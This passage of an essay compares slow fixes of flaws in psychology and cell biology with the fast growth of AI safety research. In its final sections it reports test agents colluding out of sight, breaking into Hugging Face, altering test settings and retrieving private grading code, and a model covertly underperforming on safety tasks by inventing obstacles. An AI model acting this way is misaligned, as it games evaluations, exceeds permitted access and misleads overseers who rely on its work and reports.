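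In 1967 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that HeLa cells had replaced the original cells in 18 supposedly different lines. All 18 had the same form of the enzyme G6PD as Lacks. Scientists had found that form almost only in people of African descent, but some of the lines had supposedly come from white donors. Walter Nelson-Rees, who ran a cell bank in California, continued this work in the 1970s. He also looked at chromosomes, since a line from a man should normally have a Y chromosome and HeLa has none. He found HeLa in over 40 cultures and published lists of them in *Science*.

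Both men met with disbelief and resentment, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, and in 1981 *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of acting like a vigilante. He retired from research that year. Colleagues had a lot to lose if he was right. A biologist who had spent ten years studying "liver" cells might have to accept that they were cervical cancer cells.

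The lists did not stop people from using the cells. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for papers that had used any of 451 lines for which no genuine stock is known to exist. They found 32,755, which other papers had cited about half a million times. They estimated that up to 10% of these might have been included wrongly, but their search also missed many papers that had used the lines. Some 57% had appeared since 2000, and the number published each year was still rising, though biology as a whole was growing too. The affected papers make up a little under 0.8% of all research on cells.

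The problem was far worse in some specialties. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* tested six widely used cell lines labeled as adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer of the salivary glands. None contained that cancer. Three were HeLa, one was bladder cancer, one came from mice and one from rats.

Horbach and Halffman also tracked the use of a few misidentified cell lines after the errors had been exposed. In 2001 researchers showed that the prostate cancer line ALVA-31 was really another one, PC-3. Biologists used ALVA-31 in at least 20 more papers, the latest in 2016, and only two later papers mentioned the mistake. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 to check that the results were not specific to one cell line, although the two were the same line.

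A cheap and reliable test for identifying cell lines has existed since 2001. It counts the repeats of certain short stretches of DNA at several places in the genome, and together the counts identify the donor almost uniquely. In 2016 the NIH began to require grant applicants to explain how they would check the identity of their cell lines. Horbach and Halffman mention the rule, but their data end too soon after it to show an effect.

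The evidence on what a journal can do is better. *Cell line authentication* (2022) describes three years at a journal that required proof of identity for every human cell line. About 65% of the 747 manuscripts arrived without valid documents, so most authors had not done a proper test even when the journal required one. The editors sent those manuscripts back and eventually got documents for three quarters of the 4,138 lines. They found 216 misidentified lines, nearly half of them contaminated by HeLa cells. A public database already lists 126 of the 216 as having no genuine stock, so authors could have caught many of these mistakes by looking up the line's name. The rule worked at this journal because somebody checked every manuscript, but authors could still send a rejected paper to a less strict journal.

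### Why the two fields waited

| Date | Low power in psychology | Misidentified cell lines |
|---|---|---|
| First description | 1962 | 1967 |
| Working demonstration | 1962 | 1967 |
| Public harm | None clearly traced | None clearly traced |
| Research surge | About 2012 | Unclear, perhaps about 2010 |
| Fix in general use | In part of the field by 2019 | Not by 2022 |

Psychology took about 50 years to go from a demonstration of the problem to a surge in work on it, roughly twice as long as computer scientists took to turn to buffer overflows. Some of these dates make the two fields' lags look short. Statisticians had worked out the theory of power by 1933, and counting from then would add almost 30 years to psychology's lag. The surge in work on cell lines is a guess based on published calls for action, since nobody seems to have measured that work as a share of biology.

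In both fields, the people who could have fixed the flaw gained by leaving it alone. A psychologist who ran three small studies instead of one large one had three chances at a publishable result. A biologist who tested a cell line spent money to find out whether years of work were worthless. Some biologists have over a hundred papers on Horbach and Halffman's list. The pivot penalty study found that researchers lost influence after a journal retracted a paper they had built on, so biologists had reason to fear the test result. The flaws mostly harmed readers who trusted the results and whoever paid for the research.

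Low statistical power is easier to detect than a misidentified cell line, because any reader can estimate a study's power from the sample size printed in the paper, but only someone who has the cells can test them. If difficulty of detection were the main obstacle, psychologists should have responded decades before biologists did. They responded only somewhat sooner, after failed replications had embarrassed the field and journals had changed their rules. Nelson-Rees campaigned early and very publicly against misidentified cell lines, but for decades no journal or funder made biologists act.

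Cohen's surveys showed that many findings were probably wrong, but not which ones, so Shah could reasonably say that they were not the kind of evidence he had in mind. Once psychologists had a list of famous findings that had failed to replicate, they changed a good deal within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure". The cell lines are harder for Shah to explain, because biologists went on using the misidentified lines after Gartler and Nelson-Rees had named them one by one.

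His other reply, that fields tolerate flaws that do little damage, is harder to dismiss. These flaws harm findings but have visibly hurt few people. The money involved may be large. Leonard Freedman and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the United States spends about $28 billion a year on irreproducible preclinical research, though that rough figure covers many causes besides bad cell lines. Horbach and Halffman mention drug trials that relied on misidentified cells, so some patients may have received treatments chosen on false grounds. Nobody has identified those patients, and no psychologist or biologist has had to answer to them.

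## How far machine learning had turned to safety by late 2026

Psychologists and biologists tolerated known reliability problems for about half a century. Machine learning researchers have turned to AI safety much faster, judging by the papers accepted at their three leading conferences. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted nine safety papers in 2019. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 in 2026, before NeurIPS had met.

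| Conference year | Safety share | Safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

These figures come from a 2026 count that used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 accepted papers from their titles and abstracts. The four classes were the safety of advanced AI, including models that pursue the wrong goals; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety in the table.

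If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 of them, so the growth of the field explains very little of the rise. The change passes the test for a pivot, and most of it came after 2023.

The size of the rise is less certain. Researchers may have changed their vocabulary as well as their subjects, so a paper that would have used the word "robustness" in 2019 might use "jailbreaks" and "alignment" today. The definition also leaves out a lot of older work. *Brainrot* counted over twelve times as many safety papers for 2022 as this count did, and the share it found rose by only about a third by 2025. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that papers on responsible AI increased by only 29% between 2023 and 2024. Safety papers in the narrow sense nearly quadrupled over the same year. Research therefore turned sharply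 towards the problems of advanced models, while older lines of work on reliability and fairness grew more slowly.

### Why the Observatory's estimate is lower

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, gives a much lower share. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that safety made up 2% of AI research, with about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew by 312% over that period, but its share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research grew too.

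ETO's latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, imply that about 3% of AI articles were about safety. American organizations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the worldwide total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. They also contributed to 261,681 AI articles of all kinds, or 14% of the worldwide total, which implies about 1.9 million. Part of the rise from 2% may be due to a change in the data, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* notes that the new figures use an improved database.

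Most of the gap between 3% and 8.3% arises because the figures cover different years. ETO's 3% is an average for 2019 to 2024, before the years when safety's share of conference papers was highest. In that six-year period, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, which is lower than ETO's share.

The other two differences between the estimates partly cancel out. ETO defines safety research as work to make AI systems perform their intended functions with few harmful side effects in real use, which includes explaining models' decisions, reducing bias and resisting adversarial examples. This definition raises ETO's share. But ETO covers English-language AI articles published anywhere, and about a tenth of them apply AI to medicine. These medical papers lower ETO's share because they add to the total but usually don't count as safety research.

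The safety share is 4.5% for American AI articles and 1.5% for Chinese ones, calculated from ETO's country figures. The Chinese share roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, while the American share rose by about a quarter. ETO's *Documentation* urges particular care with figures on China, because the database leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

### What the new papers study

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest safety subject at the conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019. The next largest are training methods for alignment (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Adversarial robustness was the largest until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

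*Whose Safety?* found that work on understanding models fell as a share of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, the opposite of the trend in the conference count. The two may disagree because general work on explaining models is a separate category in the conference count.

Far fewer papers address the dangers that Shah and his critics argue about. In eight years the conferences accepted 34 papers on scheming and deception, 53 on monitoring AI systems and nine on control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Together these make up about 4% of the safety papers. Researchers seem to have started with the problems closest to their existing work, as one would expect from the pivot penalty.

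Conference papers account for only part of this work, though. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety. They had to gather many of the papers they studied from the websites of companies, institutes and individual researchers. Much of the research on control and deception appears only on such sites or on blogs.

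### Who writes them

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a dedicated safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full texts did, or 16%. The number without a known link rose from four to 804. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links to organizations, but correcting for that would barely change the result. The increase is what Gleave's colleagues expected when they said far more people would work on the problem later.

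The count doesn't show how many of these authors switched to safety and how many began their careers in it. But the number of papers rose tenfold between 2023 and 2026, and newly admitted doctoral students could not easily have produced that growth alone. Established researchers, or students who had started on other subjects, probably wrote many of the papers.

People disagree about how much the new papers help. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, most of which its creator, a newcomer to the field, thought were not substantive. The post attributes this to academic careers, which reward novel papers that other academics cite. Their judgement is weak evidence because it rests on a month's work with AI-written summaries, but Carlini made a similar complaint about defences against adversarial examples.

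A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* thought that alignment probably needs very focused attention, and that people trying to do something else may not help much with its core problems. If so, Cotton-Barratt's x, the total work done before the deadline, has grown much less than the number of papers.

Companies still assign few people to safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated from public information that safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

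### How training from human feedback stopped counting as safety

Christiano, one of the optimists of 2019, helped develop training from human feedback as a safety method. In a 2017 experiment, he, Jan Leike and colleagues taught a simulated figure to do a backflip without writing a reward for backflips. A person chose the better movement in each of about 900 pairs of short clips. A reward model trained on those choices then supplied the reward.

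Language models gave the method a commercial use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many things but often didn't do what its users asked. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback to those from GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November. By a keyword count, preprints on human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

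Most work on alignment and human feedback no longer counts as safety research. Using human feedback to make a chatbot write better emails, for example, is ordinary machine learning. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) found 503 papers on alignment, human feedback and related methods among that conference's papers on language models, more than the 457 papers on alignment training in the safety count, which covered all three conferences over eight years.

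Adding the 503 papers to the safety count would raise the 2026 share from 8.3% to about 12.5%, if none of them is already counted. Whether they belong depends on what the method achieved. An optimist can say that safety researchers solved a real problem, getting models to follow instructions, and that the whole industry adopted the solution. If so, the safety share understates the field's success because it leaves out methods that have become normal practice.

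But companies adopted human feedback because it made their products useful, and its main weakness remained. The people who proposed learning rewards from human judgements had warned that models might exploit loopholes in the learned reward, and the flattering version of GPT-4o later showed how that can happen. Human feedback was more than a surface fix, since it gave users models that mostly do as they are told. But it left part of the cause in place, and researchers still had no way to check that a model behaves well when nobody can judge its work.

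Definitions of safety have also broadened. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute, people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. The post describes this as an attempt to make their concern respectable by including everyday problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The broader term probably made it easier for researchers to join the field without sharing that concern.

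### What researchers said before and after ChatGPT

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT, an interviewer spoke with 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The interviewer presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation. Common objections were that researchers would solve such problems in the normal course of development, or that testing would catch them.

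People who accepted the argument seldom wanted to work on the problem. Of the 55 who answered whether they would, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or better incentives. Some who declined said they had different priorities and skills, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. The interviewer tended to skip this question with people who had rejected the arguments, so the share interested among all 97 interviewees was probably lower.

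Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are self-reports, but they suggest that argument changes opinions more easily than it changes research.

AI Impacts' larger surveys show a similar shift in opinion. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of AI researchers who counted a version of the alignment problem among the most important problems in their field rose from 5% to 20%. The share who thought it much harder than other problems in AI rose from 9% to 26%. Yet only 1% of conference papers in 2022 were about safety.

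Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts after ChatGPT had made the subject famous. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. About a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

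Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and they included a group of safety researchers, so the results may overstate researchers' concern. Still, many researchers who think others should worry about catastrophe seem to know little about the arguments for doing so.

### Why the share rose

Language models fit the timing best. The largest proportional jump in the conference count, from 101 papers to 370, came in 2024. Most of the researchers behind the 2024 papers did their work in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and in the same year Meta released language models that other researchers could download and study. A researcher could now get a model to break its safety rules in an afternoon. The 2022 interviews suggest this mattered, since some researchers said they were waiting for problems they could see in current systems.

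Commercial need explains part of the rise. Companies can't sell a chatbot that ignores instructions or explains how to build a bomb, so they have reason to fund research on human feedback and jailbreaks, and to hire students who know about them. Commercial need explains the rise of interpretability less well, because few customers choose a model because researchers can understand its internal workings. Interpretability did become much easier to study once researchers could download capable models, and language models also raised interesting scientific questions. Because these models became easy to test and commercially valuable at almost the same time, we can't fully separate the effect of easier research from that of commercial need.

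Dedicated funding probably played a smaller direct role. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest private funder, increased its yearly spending on technical safety from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The number of papers surged three years later, and most of the new authors had no known link to such funders. Interpretability, the largest subject, had received only about $1 million in itemized grants by mid-2026, although companies and general grants paid for more of it. Governments have also spent much more since 2023, too late to explain the start of the surge.

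Early money and arguments may have mattered indirectly. They supported the small groups that developed human feedback, interpretability and red-teaming, and newcomers could then use those methods to study language models. A researcher who spent 2018 developing a method that hundreds of others adopted in 2024 may have had more influence than a count of researcher-years suggests.

Persuasion alone doesn't explain this shift well. By 2022 many more researchers considered alignment important, but the papers came only once there was something to experiment on. The papers' subjects also suggest that most newcomers were not drawn by fear of an AI takeover. An alignment researcher who taught at a university during these years recalls that the usual attitude changed from dismissing the alignment problem to accepting it while denying that it could cause extinction.

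The surge supports Shah's prediction that mainstream researchers would turn to safety once they could see problems, and before a disaster. It came about eight years after the warning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and 64 years after the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people must be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. But the subjects researchers chose fit Dai's view of which problems get attention. Arb Research made a special effort to include obscure work in its review and admits that it ended up mostly with "legible work on legible problems".

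### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, which makes the episode similar to reward hacking. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

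This comes close to half of the trigger Shah described in 2019, an AI system "deliberately" doing something its makers did not want. It also did no known physical harm, so people had a chance to respond before anything worse happened.

People responded within weeks, mostly by changing policies and practices. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Axios reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed it. OpenAI built a new test for models that go beyond their permitted targets. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken unintended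 actions on real websites.

None of this shows a change in research, and it is too early to measure one. Researchers had submitted their papers for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2026 before the July break-in, so it can't have caused the rise in the table. The next of these conferences, ICLR 2027, accepted submissions until 25 September, which left about two months for anyone who started a project in response.

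Even the ICLR 2027 papers will be hard to compare with earlier ones. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* sets a limit of 20 papers per author, and of one for people who have never published at a major AI conference. If safety attracts unusually many newcomers, the second limit could lower its share of papers even while interest rises. ICLR's list of topics also groups safety with fairness and privacy, so someone will again have to classify the papers one by one to separate them.

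Until then, the best evidence is the companies' behaviour, which resembles Microsoft's after Code Red. They acted quickly on a failure that had embarrassed them, and OpenAI also had a legal reason to act, since California sued it in November over the break-in. Outside researchers may find such incidents difficult to study because they can't easily run 1,200 agents or see the internal records.

### Covertly poor work on safety research

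AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, including safety research. In his 2025 interview, Shah expected safety research to speed up along with the rest because the two kinds of work are similar. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (4 November 2026) gives a reason to doubt this.

OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when it helped with some safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

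The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Some safety research looks bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade a monitor in order to build a better monitor. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If the same gap held across all safety research, an AI system would get about five eighths as much done on safety as on capabilities with the same computing power. That is probably too pessimistic, because most interpretability work contains little that a model would object to. But the tasks it does object to include deliberately building models that misbehave, and researchers need those models to test their defences.

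A company could make up for a shortfall by spending more on safety, but only if it noticed the shortfall, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this one. A researcher who gets a poor result from an AI assistant may also conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon an idea that a more willing assistant would have shown to be sound.
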